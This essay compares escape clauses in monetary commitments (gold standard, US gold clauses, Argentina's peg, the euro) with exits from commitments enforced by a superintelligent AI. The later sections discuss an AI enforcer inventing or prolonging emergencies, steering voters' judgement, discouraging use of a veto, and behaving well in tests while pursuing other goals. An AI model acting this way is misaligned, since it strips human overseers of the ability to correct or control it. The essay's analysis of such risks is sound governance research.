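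Suspensions of the gold standard provide examples of both possibilities. During the American Civil War, investors expected the greenback to recover, but in 1931 they did not have that confidence in the pound. Even a trusted government may face a run just before a suspension, since anyone who might need gold during the next two years has a reason to withdraw it before the suspension begins.

Like Antipa and Chamley, Obstfeld thinks politics helped governments keep their gold parities before 1914. He adds that people then held politicians less responsible for downturns than they do today. A modern government could write a promise to return to parity into law, but investors would still ask whether the government could survive the unemployment needed to keep that promise.

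## Commitments written without an exit

Obstfeld's case for an irrevocable peg is that an escape clause can trap a country in a bad equilibrium. Omitting the clause probably makes exit harder, because the government would have to openly break its word and hurt people who relied on it. To say that it makes exit impossible is a much stronger claim. Only an impossible exit would rule out a bad equilibrium for certain, because people can still fear an exit that is merely difficult.

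In Obstfeld's first example, if workers expect no devaluation, an exit cost of about 21 squared percentage points stops the government from devaluing even after a 3 percent shock, the worst in the model. After an unforeseen 10 percent shock, the government would gain about 173 by devaluing, so it would devalue despite the exit cost. An exit cost that looks prohibitive when people make a commitment may therefore be too small to hold them to it in a disaster they did not imagine.

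### Gold clauses in American bonds

From the First World War until 1933, most US government bonds and many private bonds and mortgages contained a gold clause. The borrower promised to repay in gold coin, based on the dollar's gold content when the loan was made. If the government later reduced that content, the borrower would owe more of the new dollars. The standard clause made no exception for wars or depressions.

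These clauses made devaluation extremely expensive for borrowers. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) cites official estimates that they covered $100 billion of private debt and $20 billion of government debt, when national income was about $66 billion a year. After the devaluation of January 1934, each old gold dollar was worth $1.69 in new dollars. Under the clauses, private borrowers would have owed $169 billion. Railways and cities still collected their fares and taxes in new dollars.

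Congress removed this obstacle on 5 June 1933, before the devaluation, by declaring gold clauses to be against public policy and allowing borrowers to repay every debt dollar for dollar in ordinary currency. Lenders' wide use of the clauses gave the government more reason to cancel them. A congressional committee explained that the clauses would hardly have mattered if only a few contracts had contained them, but almost all did.

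#### A right without a remedy

Creditors sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided their cases on 18 February 1935. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.*, five of the nine justices upheld the cancellation of gold clauses in private contracts. They held that private parties cannot limit Congress's power over money by making contracts with each other, and that such contracts had a "congenital infirmity."

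The government's own bonds were harder to dismiss, because Congress itself had made the promise. John Perry owned a $10,000 bond from 1918 and asked for $16,931.25, the value of the promised gold in new dollars. The Treasury offered him $10,000, which was 41 percent less. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress could not use its power over money to cancel its own debts. If it could, the Constitution would allow the government to make only "a vain promise". Yet Perry received nothing extra, for the following reasons:

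1. A creditor who sues for breach of contract can recover only an actual loss.
2. Congress had lawfully restricted the ownership and export of gold, so Perry could not have sold gold coins abroad or on a free market at home.
3. Inside the United States, the coins would have been worth only their face value as money.
4. Perry had not shown that the $10,000 bought less than he was entitled to, so a larger payment would have enriched him unjustly.

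The last point has some merit, since consumer prices were lower in 1934 than in 1918. But the bond promised a weight of gold, and the government itself had imposed the restrictions that made the loss disappear. Justice Harlan Stone, whose vote gave Hughes his majority, observed that the government could have paid the extra amount in paper money; only the resolution of June 1933 prevented it. Stone also doubted that it would help Perry to be told he had an inviolable right while the Court denied him any remedy. Vladeck, in *178. The Gold Clause Cases*, counts roughly eight justices who thought the government had acted unconstitutionally, but only the four dissenters would have done anything about it. Writing for them, McReynolds (1935) called the outcome a "repudiation of national obligations".

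A ruling for Perry might not have forced the government to pay. The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025) describes a meeting on 10 January 1935, while the Court was hearing the cases. President Roosevelt said he could not accept an adverse decision, and the officials present considered defying the Court or adding justices to it. One of them, Robert Jackson, mentioned President Grant's 1870 appointments to the Court, after which it reversed its ruling against the greenbacks. Roosevelt drafted a speech explaining why he would not comply. According to Baude (2015), he planned to stop payments on the bonds for 90 days and then rely on sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the government without its consent.

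Roosevelt used the same principle after winning. In June 1935 he asked Congress to withdraw its consent to such lawsuits, calling that consent "an act of grace" (Roosevelt, 1935, *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds*). Congress agreed, so bondholders who might later have been able to prove a loss could no longer sue.

#### How little the government paid for leaving

If breaking an unconditional promise were very costly, the Treasury should have had trouble borrowing afterwards. Edwards and colleagues found little sign of this. In the three years before June 1933, investors applied for 5.2 times as much Treasury debt as was on offer, and in the next three years, 5.9 times. When the Treasury offered to exchange maturing gold-clause bonds for new ones without the clause, holders of more than 80 percent of them accepted. After the rulings, bonds that still carried the cancelled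 clause yielded only about 0.08 percentage points less than bonds without it, perhaps because some investors hoped that the Court would reverse itself or that the country would return to gold.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that investors saw the breach as an excusable default. Alternatively, many bondholders may not have felt cheated, because they received the full number of dollars printed on the bond. Some investors did look for safety elsewhere, since yields on dollar bonds issued by Britain, France and Switzerland fell almost to zero within months. Gomes and co-authors, in research summarised on VoxEU, found that companies with gold-clause debt invested less in 1933 and 1934 while they waited to learn how much they owed. The effect reversed after the Court ruled.

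The gold clauses made devaluing more expensive mainly by increasing what borrowers would owe, and Congress could cancel that increase with a resolution. Argentina's Congress tried something similar in 2002, with far worse results.

### Argentina's one-to-one peso

In early 1991 Argentine prices were rising by 27 percent a month. That April the government introduced convertibility, which required the central bank to sell a dollar to anyone who offered one peso. The system was close to a currency board, which can issue money only if it holds foreign reserves to back it, though up to a third of Argentina's reserves could be the government's own dollar bonds. Inflation fell to single digits by 1993, and the economy grew by about 6 percent a year from 1991 to 1998.

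The law did contain one way out, but only if the system succeeded. It required the central bank to charge no more than one peso for a dollar, so the peso could rise but not fall. Domingo Cavallo, the economy minister who introduced the system, said that Argentina could lawfully leave it only when the peso had become a strong international currency.

#### Raising the stakes

*Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003) argues that Argentina's government kept making it more expensive to leave the peg in order to prove that it never would. The government borrowed in dollars and let private utilities set their charges in dollars. Regulators did not specifically discourage banks from lending dollars to people who earned pesos, because warning about a devaluation would have suggested that the authorities thought it possible. The paper compares this strategy to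 Hernán Cortés destroying his ships so that his men could not turn back.

Investors never fully believed the parity would last. Peso loans carried higher interest than dollar loans throughout the 1990s, and the gap widened sharply during crises. Savers put more and more of their long-term deposits into dollars. De la Torre and colleagues think the high exit cost reassured people in calm periods but increased the scope for self-fulfilling runs. If a devaluation would ruin the banks, even a small chance of one is a reason to withdraw money.

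Obstfeld wanted the penalty for an exit to fall only on the minister who devalues. In Argentina, the losses that were supposed to deter an exit fell on borrowers, depositors and banks when the exit came.

#### The collapse

The dollar rose in the late 1990s, and the peso rose with it. In January 1999 Brazil, an important trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentine goods became expensive, and the economy entered a long recession. By one estimate cited by de la Torre and colleagues, the peso was overvalued by about 50 percent in 2000. Because the government could not devalue, wages and prices had to fall, which made debts harder to repay.

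In 2001 the authorities began to undermine the rule without repealing it. Cavallo, who had returned as economy minister, taxed imports and subsidised exports, which amounted to a devaluation for trade. The government also removed limits on the central bank's power to lend newly created pesos to banks. When lenders would no longer finance the national and provincial governments, both paid some of their bills in small bonds that people used as money. By the end of the year these bonds made up about 26 percent of the pesos in circulation.

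Savers first moved from peso to dollar deposits and then out of the banks. Forty-seven of the fifty largest banks lost deposits in the year to November 2001. In de la Torre and colleagues' statistical model, differences in banks' soundness accounted for 19 percent of the explained variation in peso deposit changes before the crisis and less than 4 percent during it. Savers were evidently fleeing the currency, whatever they thought of their own bank. In December the government restricted cash withdrawals, riots broke out, the president resigned, and Argentina defaulted on its debt. In January 2002 Congress repealed the one-to-one parity.

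Argentina and the IMF had no agreed plan for ending the peso's peg to the dollar. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (2004) found that IMF staff had considered possible exits after Brazil's devaluation but had not raised them with the Argentine authorities, partly because a leak might have started a run. In 2001 the IMF raised its lending commitments to $22 billion, while the authorities refused to discuss alternatives. The evaluators thought that some of this money would have been better spent on limiting the damage from an exit. They recommended that the IMF decide at the start of any crisis what would count as failure and what it would do then. But a government that has promised never to abandon a peg would find it hard to admit to having such a plan.

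The government therefore improvised, converting dollar loans into pesos at one to one and dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos to the dollar. A $10,000 loan became a debt of 10,000 pesos, and a $10,000 deposit became 14,000 pesos, before adjustments for inflation. A bank that had funded the loan with the deposit was short 4,000 pesos. Within months a dollar cost three pesos, so the debt was worth about $3,300 and the deposit about $4,700. The government, which had just defaulted on its existing bonds, promised to compensate banks with new ones.

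De la Torre and colleagues compare four ways of leaving:

| Way out | Existing dollar loans and deposits | Exchange rate afterwards | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the peso float | Stay in dollars | Floats | People who earn pesos can't repay dollar loans |
| Convert contracts, then float (close to what happened) | Become pesos | Floats | Savers lose money and rush to buy dollars |
| Adopt the dollar completely | Stay in dollars | None | Wages and prices still have to fall |
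| Keep savings and loans in dollars, with a new currency for wages and shopping | Stay in dollars | New currency floats | Many borrowers still suffer, and people may reject the new money |

They prefer the last option and consider the forced conversion the worst. They had the benefit of hindsight, and no country had shown that their preferred plan would work. But they make a good case that planning could have reduced the damage, even though every option was painful.

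The missing exit was only one cause of the collapse. The IMF's evaluators mainly blame Argentine governments for borrowing too much under a system that left them little room for error. An explicit right to devalue might also have made inflation harder to stop in 1991. Even the refusal to plan for an exit made some sense to people who thought the system was fundamentally different from an ordinary peg. Hanke (2001), in *Argentina Is No Turkey*, defended the system on those grounds ten months before it ended.

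Argentina's forced conversion was more harmful than the American one partly because the peso lost over two-thirds of its value, compared with 41 percent for the dollar against gold. Argentina also depended on foreign lenders, whereas Americans held most of the US government's debt. Roosevelt's government had reopened the banks before Congress cancelled the gold clauses, while Argentina changed its contracts during a bank run.

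### The euro

The European Union's treaties require governments to "irrevocably" fix the rate at which the euro replaces a country's currency. They contain no procedure for giving up the euro alone, although Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a country leave the EU, as the World Economic Forum (2015) explained during the Greek crisis.

In *Withdrawal and Expulsion from the EU and EMU*, a 2009 legal paper published by the European Central Bank, Athanassiou concluded that a country could not lawfully leave the euro and stay in the EU. He also thought expulsion was next to impossible. Euromoney's *Can Greece abandon the euro without quitting the EU?* adds that the EU's court might strike down a national currency that Greece introduced on its own. But a 2016 article on Oxford Law Blogs argued that there were good reasons not to rule out expulsion in extreme situations. The member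 states could create an exit by amending the treaties, but all of them would have to agree.

Even the lawful route through Article 50 is of little use in a currency crisis, because it normally gives a departing country up to two years to negotiate. Britain could announce its departure from the EU in 2017 without a bank run because it had its own currency. If a euro country did the same, depositors would have months to move their money abroad before a new, weaker currency replaced the euro.

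#### Greece in 2015

In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that had promised to end the spending cuts attached to the country's emergency loans. The following month the Jacques Delors Institute (2015) described how Greece could leave the euro in practice, despite having no legal way to do so. The government might run out of euros and issue a parallel currency, or the ECB and the other euro countries might push Greece out by restricting its banks' access to money. The institute thought an orderly exit looked impossible.

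Part of this sequence took place in Greece. Savers withdrew about a quarter of Greek bank deposits between November 2014 and June 2015. On 28 June the ECB declined to increase its emergency support, and the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July voters rejected the creditors' terms by 61 percent to 39. The President of the European Commission said the Commission had a detailed plan for a Greek exit, and the German finance ministry proposed that Greece take a "time-out" from the euro of at least five years. This would have resembled a suspension of the gold standard, except that the proposal set no terms for Greece's return.

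On 13 July the Greek government accepted strict conditions for a new loan of up to €86 billion, and Greece kept the euro. The absence of an exit clause probably influenced this decision, because leaving would have meant introducing a new currency while the banks were closed and without an agreed legal procedure. But most Greeks also wanted to keep the euro, and the other members offered the loan. Argentina, by contrast, lost its foreign support in December 2001, a few weeks before it gave up parity with the dollar.

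#### Bulgaria's move from a currency board

Bulgaria introduced a currency board in 1997 to end a hyperinflation, tying its currency, the lev, to the German mark and later to the euro. On 1 January 2026 it adopted the euro at 1.95583 leva, the rate it had kept since 1999. Before the switch, parliament could have changed the rate by amending the central bank law. To restore the lev now, Bulgaria would have to leave the EU, break EU law or persuade every other member to change the treaties, and it would also have to replace all its cash.

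Joining the euro also reduced one of the main dangers of a currency board. Bulgaria's central bank had separate issue and banking departments, like the Bank of England after 1844, and could lend to struggling banks only within narrow limits. Sound Bulgarian banks can now borrow from a system that creates euros. Estonia and Lithuania had done the same in 2011 and 2015. All three countries planned to leave their currency boards for a stronger commitment, so savers had little reason to pull their money out beforehand.

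### How much the missing clause achieved

The best evidence for omitting an exit is that no country has left the euro. Britain and Italy left the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which allowed departures, in 1992. Several euro countries faced a longer and deeper crisis after 2009 and stayed. With no legal way to leave, their governments had more reason to negotiate, and their partners had more reason to lend.

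But investors still considered an exit possible. In 2012 they demanded extra interest from Italy and Spain, partly because they feared that the euro would break up. Those rates fell without any change to the treaties, after Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency and the ECB announced it was ready to buy government bonds. A central bank that can create the currency people are demanding is a much stronger defence than the absence of an exit clause. Argentina lacked this defence because it could not create dollars. The euro's survival is therefore only moderate evidence that leaving out the exit worked.

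The United States and Argentina abandoned their commitments even though neither commitment had an escape clause. They could do so, as Britain had in 1931, because a legislature can undo what an earlier one promised. Greece never left the euro, but officials had plans for its departure, and the ECB could have made staying almost impossible by withdrawing its support from Greek banks.

The American and Argentine commitments had no written exit, but both governments could still leave them. Unlike the gold standard's wartime exit, these exits had no agreed trigger or promise of return, and no rule for sharing the losses. Whoever controlled the government during the crisis decided these terms, and bondholders and depositors had little say. Leaving remained possible because the people who enforced the promises could change their minds or be replaced by people who wanted to leave.

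## Could a commitment enforced by a superintelligence include a safe exit?

Congress could cancel the gold clauses in 1933 because the courts and the Treasury carried out the new law instead of the old promise. A superintelligent enforcer, an AI system far more capable than humans and with the power to hold people to an earlier commitment, might keep enforcing the original terms whatever a later legislature decided. People who thought they might one day need an exit would have to write it in at the start.

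Nobody has given an AI system such power, but several writers have proposed exits from commitments that advanced AI would shape or enforce.

### Exits proposed for advanced AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a superintelligence that would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Because such a system might work as designed and still harm people, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system took control. The judge would answer only 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

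Yudkowsky thought programmers were entitled to refuse to launch the system, but not to adjust the result to suit themselves. Programmers who keep rejecting outcomes until they see one they like are in effect choosing the result, so he suggested a limit of about three attempts.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains why the judge should say so little. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and inspected its plans, they might have rejected a good future because it lacked glorious deaths in battle. But without any inspection, a programming error could have destroyed them. Limiting the judge to a single yes or no lets it stop a disaster while leaving little room for meddling.

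The Last Judge can only veto the start of the commitment. Yudkowsky also wanted a way out afterwards, and complained that people who proposed fixed moral principles for AI never thought of writing "any escape clause" in case they had chosen the wrong ones. In his own design, the system would work out whether humanity, on reflection, still wanted it and, if not, would replace itself or shut down, so the exit would depend on the system's own judgment.

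O’Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, looked instead at contracts and treaties that people might sign before advanced AI transforms the world. Nobody could list every circumstance that such an agreement might meet, just as nobody could write a full contingent rule for money. O'Keefe's solution is to leave some decisions until later, within limits that the parties set now. The report describes five legal tools for this:

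- An option lets one party decide later whether to accept fixed terms.
- Impossibility doctrines release a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the agreement.
- A contractual standard, such as "best efforts", states a general duty and leaves the details to the circumstances.
- A renegotiation clause requires new talks after certain changes.
- Third-party resolution gives a dispute to an expert, a standing board or an arbitrator.

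The closest legal equivalent to the gold standard's wartime exit is a force majeure clause, which suspends a contractual duty while an outside event prevents a party from performing it. That party must not have caused the event, must show that it is a real obstacle, must be unable to overcome it with reasonable effort, and must notify the other side. Treaty law has a broader exit for a fundamental change of circumstances, but O'Keefe cites a legal scholar who found that no country had ever used it successfully in court.

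Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a commitment could last for millions of years, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution faithful to its original purpose. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In a hard case, for example, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI and ask them to decide.

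An institution like this could still allow some kinds of change. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that only certain people's decisions could change. They think it could be good to protect an institution from all sources of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers bargains that people can make only while nobody knows who will end up with more. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of future resources or with 1. If each cares equally about every tenfold increase, each would value this gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units. Both would much prefer an agreement that gave them 5,000 each.

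To limit the risk of a bad bargain, the parties could set an expiry date or settle only the next 20 years. They could also agree to void the deal if a future AI model found that it was a mistake when they made it. The model would have to distinguish mistakes from regret, because anyone who loses a bet wishes they had not made it.

### Who checks the trigger, and who checks the enforcer?

These proposals come from AI research and contract law, and nobody can yet test whether monetary models apply to them. The models are most promising as a guide to what should trigger an exit. Halac and Yared found that cheaper audits justify a wider escape clause. A superintelligence with access to laboratories and hospitals might establish within hours whether an emergency was real. If people could rely on its findings, they could allow exits for many emergencies besides war.

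Halac and Yared assume that the auditor reports the truth. People could see a war for themselves, but a superintelligence would be most useful for emergencies they can't see, and in those cases they can't tell whether it is right.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares a superintelligent authority with a central bank. Legislators can see whether the bank has met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint someone else. These checks are fairly independent, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee. With a superintelligence, all of them could weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate the system's work. This could happen even if the system is trying to do its job.

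Rost therefore requires that identifiable human institutions hold any override power and be able to use it in practice, without needing abilities beyond their own. By this standard, a clause that lets people leave after two votes would be acceptable, provided that the enforcer obeys the result, but one that lets them leave only if they can prove the enforcer wrong about a complicated scientific question would fail.

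It would take a long time to discover that an enforcer was unreliable, because emergencies are rare. The four core gold-standard countries had only seven suspensions in more than a century. An enforcer that misjudged a third of all emergencies would have about a 6 percent chance of getting seven in a row right. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in many simulated situations. This would help, but a system might behave well in tests and pursue other goals in use.

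Administrative law already deals with a milder version of this problem, since it governs agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts overseeing them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on this body of law, which covers what an agency may decide and which procedures it must follow. Humans could check whether an AI enforcer had given notice and published its evidence, much as the Supreme Court checked the president's procedure in the Lisa Cook case. But following the procedure would not prove that the enforcer's conclusion was right.

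Adding a separate judge may not help if the judge shares the enforcer's mistakes. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a judge that is a computed, better-informed version of a real person. If programmers build both this judge and the AI's goal on the same false assumption about human minds, the judge could approve a terrible outcome.

The post also describes simpler failures, such as the switch not working or reckless people removing it. Even a careful team might disable a judge that keeps saying no, if they think it is malfunctioning and fear that a rival will launch a worse system first. The post accepts that a judge might still be useful, but compares it to a seatbelt, which is dangerous if the driver believes it protects against everything. An ordinary human judge would avoid the problem of a faulty copy, but would understand less about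 the future they were approving.

### Who would pay for an exit?

Obstfeld's exit cost works only if it falls on the policymaker who chooses to leave. A superintelligent enforcer outside the government's control could make that cost more credible, because it could impose the cost every time a policymaker left.

It would still matter who bore the penalty. Forethought suggests that a country could install AI-controlled systems able to damage it if it broke an agreement. Ordinary citizens would suffer much of the damage, as they did when Argentina left its currency peg. A clause that removed ministers from office after they voted for a suspension would be closer to what Obstfeld had in mind. But if the whole population decided by referendum, there would be no separate policymaker to penalize.

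If the AI decides when an emergency exists, the penalty has to influence the AI. Rost points out that there is no equivalent of dismissing an official when the decision-maker isn't a person. O'Keefe's discussion of contract law suggests a partial substitute. Economists argue that losses from unexpected events should fall on the party better able to prevent or insure against them, and courts often rule this way. By the same logic, an agreement could make the AI's developers pay for false emergencies, which would give them a reason to test the AI thoroughly before handing over control.

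### Would the commitment come back?

A superintelligent enforcer could improve most on the gold standard by guaranteeing that a suspended commitment is restored. Even the most faithful governments postponed their return to gold, but an enforcer could restore a commitment on the agreed date, whether or not the parties still wanted it. People who were sure of this would have less reason to treat a suspension as the end of the commitment.

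The guarantee holds only if the enforcer keeps working during the suspension. In a plague or a war, the agreement can lift one obligation and leave the enforcer in charge of restoring it. The same clause can't easily cover a fault in the enforcer itself, because people would have to suspend the enforcer and then decide for themselves whether to switch it back on.

Some changes are also impossible to reverse. A government that returned to gold could restore exactly the old price, but if people suspended a ban on a dangerous technology, they would still know how to make it when the ban returned. The enforcer could destroy equipment and watch laboratories more closely, but the technology would still be easier to build than before the suspension.

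*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, finds that current stop provisions almost entirely neglect structured reopening, which means bringing a system back into operation in steps that depend on evidence. This gap would matter if people stopped a superintelligent enforcer and later wanted to restart it.

### Preparing for the exit

In Obstfeld's loop, expecting a devaluation helps to bring it about. Something similar could plausibly happen in arms control. Suppose two countries have banned a weapon but may suspend the ban if either faces a serious threat. Each trains staff and collects materials in case the other leaves first. These preparations are threatening to the other country, so they can create the emergency that justifies suspending the ban.

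The strength of the loop depends on how strongly each side reacts. If one country makes 100 units of preparations and each later response is half the size of the one before, the total approaches 200. If each response is 1.5 times the previous one, the preparations grow without limit. An enforcer that blocked half of every response would cut that multiple from 1.5 to 0.75, and the total would approach 400. Monetary authorities had no comparable way to stop workers from asking for higher wages.

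The enforcer can block only what it detects, and Forethought warns that countries might find it fairly easy to secretly build up the most important technologies. Expiry dates are also risky, because countries that know an agreement is about to end may race to strengthen their position before the next round of talks, and the agreement may collapse early.

O'Keefe notes that renegotiation favours whichever side has become more powerful, and suggests making that side pay heavily if the talks fail. Courts might struggle to collect the payment from a country that had just become dominant. A superintelligent enforcer might be able to collect it, if the enforcer was still stronger than that country.

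### Would the unwritten exit disappear?

Finnveden and colleagues explain how AI could close the kind of unwritten exit that the United States and Argentina used. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces turned against them or stood aside. AI systems that stayed loyal to an institution's goals would do neither, and a sufficiently powerful institution could also defeat any rebellion from outside. The AI enforcers also would not grow old and be replaced by successors with different views.

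This assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the intended goals, which Finnveden and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. It also assumes that nobody captures the enforcer. Forethought observes that control of a world police force would be an enormous prize, but thinks AI systems designed jointly by rival powers could in principle be tamper-proof.

If those assumptions held, leaving out an exit could produce lock-in, a state in which an important feature of the future has become very hard to change. A written exit would then be more valuable than it was under the gold standard, because people could not improvise one if the drafters had made a mistake. It would also be abused more, since everyone who wanted to escape the commitment would have to use it.

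### Three ways to abuse an exit

#### People leave for convenience

The main worry in monetary history was that a government that wanted to spend more or win an election would call its situation an emergency. The usual defences are a narrow trigger, a delay and a private penalty for exit. A superintelligent enforcer could make these much stronger. Sweden's central bank left gold in 1914 without the parliamentary votes that the constitution required, but an AI enforcer could keep an obligation in force until the votes had taken place.

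#### The enforcer misuses the emergency

An enforcer that decides when the escape clause applies could deny a real emergency and hold people to a harmful rule. It could also invent an emergency to change the rule or gain extra powers, or prolong one that was nearly over. Rost warns that a crisis encourages an authority to act beyond its mandate, and that people are likely to approve afterwards if the action worked.

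Ancient Rome gave its dictators six months to deal with an emergency. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus defeated the enemy and resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks the time limit worked because the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, and because he belonged to a community that could punish him for staying in power. A superintelligence might face neither restraint. A fixed end date would still help, because anyone could tell when it had passed, but people would need some way to enforce it.

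One defence is to require both a human vote and a finding by the AI. Suppose voters misjudge 10 percent of both real and false emergencies, the AI misjudges 1 percent of each, and their errors are independent.

| Who must agree to an exit | False emergencies that lead to an exit | Real emergencies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Voters alone | 10% | 10% |
| The enforcer alone | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 0.1% | 10.9% |
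| Either one | 10.9% | 0.1% |

These rates are hypothetical, but they show that the rule should depend on which mistake would be worse. Requiring both to agree protects people from an invented emergency but lets the enforcer block the exit in a real one. Letting either act alone stops the enforcer from blocking the exit but removes the protection against an invented emergency.

#### The enforcer shapes people's judgement

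The calculation fails if voters learn about the emergency only from the enforcer. The vote then repeats the enforcer's finding and adds no protection. The enforcer could sway the vote without lying, by choosing which facts to report first or by reassuring people whenever they began to consider leaving.

In Lohmann's model, the central banker can avoid an override only by giving way on policy. A superintelligent enforcer could also avoid one by changing what people believe or want, while keeping its policy the same. If people never used the override, that might be because they were satisfied, as in Lohmann's model, or because the enforcer had talked them out of using it.

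*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an AI that cares about human welfare may have reason to keep people from using a veto if it sees no chance that the veto would correct a mistake. It can do so without harming anyone.

The Last Judge faces a similar danger. The one-bit limit restricts only the judge's effect on the system, so the system could still influence the judge. Arbital warns that the simulated future might contain material that directly manipulates a human mind.

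People would need information from sources the enforcer does not control. Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another. This should help if different organisations build them for different purposes, but systems with similar training could share blind spots. People could also let anyone call a vote, so the enforcer could not keep the question off the agenda.

### A ban with four possible exits

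This hypothetical comparison uses an invented treaty and invented numbers. The treaty bans engineered viruses that can spread from person to person, and a superintelligent enforcer monitors every laboratory. If a natural plague appeared that only a self-spreading vaccine could stop in time, the ban would prevent anyone from making the vaccine. Under each of the first two designs below, a suspension would let a few named laboratories make it for up to twelve months.

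| Design | A real plague | A government wants the technology as a weapon | The enforcer wrongly blocks ordinary vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human votes, 60 days apart | The vaccine comes late | It must win both votes under a false pretext | Voters can suspend the ban |
| The AI judges the trigger | Work can start within days | An honest enforcer refuses | The enforcer must recognise its own error |
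| The ban expires after 20 years | No vaccine unless the ban happens to have expired | It can prepare and wait | The error lasts until the ban expires |
| No exit | No vaccine | It has no lawful route | The error may last indefinitely |

The human vote fits Rost's condition best, because people need only cast and count votes. But it is slow, and if infections double every ten days, there are 64 times as many after 60 days. The treaty could save time by letting laboratories start work after the first vote and release the vaccine only after the second, but a dangerous virus would exist before the final decision. A delay gives people time to recover from panic and consult other experts, though it also gives a persuasive enforcer more time to influence them.

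An AI-judged trigger is the best choice if the enforcer is honest and accurate, since it is fast and hard for governments to abuse. If the enforcer is unreliable, people have no remedy. The treaty could reduce this risk by making the enforcer publish evidence, such as patient samples and death counts, that hospitals and independent laboratories could use to confirm the emergency. This would not work for an emergency that only a superintelligence could understand.

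If a commitment expires automatically, nobody has to decide whether there is an emergency, so nobody can escape the commitment by faking one. The prospect of a review can also persuade countries to sign. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. But the expiry date is unrelated to when a plague might come, and governments that wanted the weapon could spend the last few years preparing to build it. Expiry is therefore better suited to correcting an outdated agreement than to handling an emergency.

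With no exit, the treaty gives the best protection against a false pretext, but people who might have lived die in the plague. This design also depends most heavily on the enforcer's judgement, because no vote could overrule the enforcer if it misread the ban and blocked ordinary vaccines.

Every exit in the table works only if the enforcer obeys it. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost notes that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits it could overcome. It might do so because its developers had given it the right values, or because it saw human trust as useful. Developers might also find a technical barrier that no amount of intelligence could defeat, but nobody has demonstrated one for a superintelligence. The wording of a clause therefore can't by itself make the exit safe.

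The human vote looks like the best of these designs if people could survive a mistaken suspension, they have independent information, and the suspension has a fixed end date. This conclusion combines Rost's condition with evidence from monetary history, but no experiment directly supports it.

### The case for leaving out the exit

Some mistakes might be too serious to risk even once. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of weapons that could make civilisation collapse, which many groups might agree to ban permanently. The gold standard's wartime exit was tolerable partly because a government that abused it did limited and mostly reversible damage. Suspending a ban on such a weapon could do permanent damage, even if the ban were later restored.

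A simple comparison shows how demanding the standard could be. An exit for emergencies is worth having if:

p × B > q × H

Here p is the chance of a real emergency, B is the harm the exit would then prevent, q is the chance of a wrongful exit, and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a real emergency has a 20 percent chance of occurring in a century, and a wrongful exit would do 100 times as much harm as a justified one would prevent. The exit is then worth having only if the chance of a wrongful exit is below 0.2 percent a century, which few human institutions could promise.

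Even an exit that people never use can reduce the value of a commitment. In Forethought's example, a deal that is certain to hold gives each power 5,000 units. If both think there is a 10 percent chance that the deal will collapse and return them to the original gamble, it is worth only about 3,400 units to each. Wartime lenders applied a similar discount when they doubted that a government would return to gold. If an exit creates enough doubt, the parties may be able to reach an agreement only by leaving it out.

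But this argument assumes that the commitment and its enforcer are sound. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one of them contains a serious error, and that correcting it would prevent ten times as much harm as a justified emergency exit. Adding this benefit raises the acceptable chance of wrongful use from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. With these invented figures, most of the case for an exit comes from the possibility that the founders made a mistake. This risk gets less attention in monetary models because legislatures could usually amend a bad rule.

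Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's considered wishes might produce a permanent bill of rights, binding even on people who later changed their minds. But he refused to write one into the initial system, because he thought that if he chose ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also warned that letting earlier generations veto later changes could do harm. Many people in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including changes that most people now regard as moral progress.

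One compromise is to make the ban on the weapon permanent but the enforcer replaceable. People could then vote to replace a faulty enforcer with another system without legalising the weapon. This would not help if the ban itself was a mistake, and a government could try to exploit weak enforcement during the transfer. To avoid a gap, the new enforcer could take over before the old one stopped, but the two might then disagree about who was in charge.

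Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become more stable gradually, first planning for a few decades and later for centuries. Founders could likewise start with a usable exit and narrow it as people learned more about the enforcer. Including an exit from the start matters because people may be unable to add one later. However, the exit would be widest in the early years, when governments might still be racing one another and the enforcer would have the shortest record.
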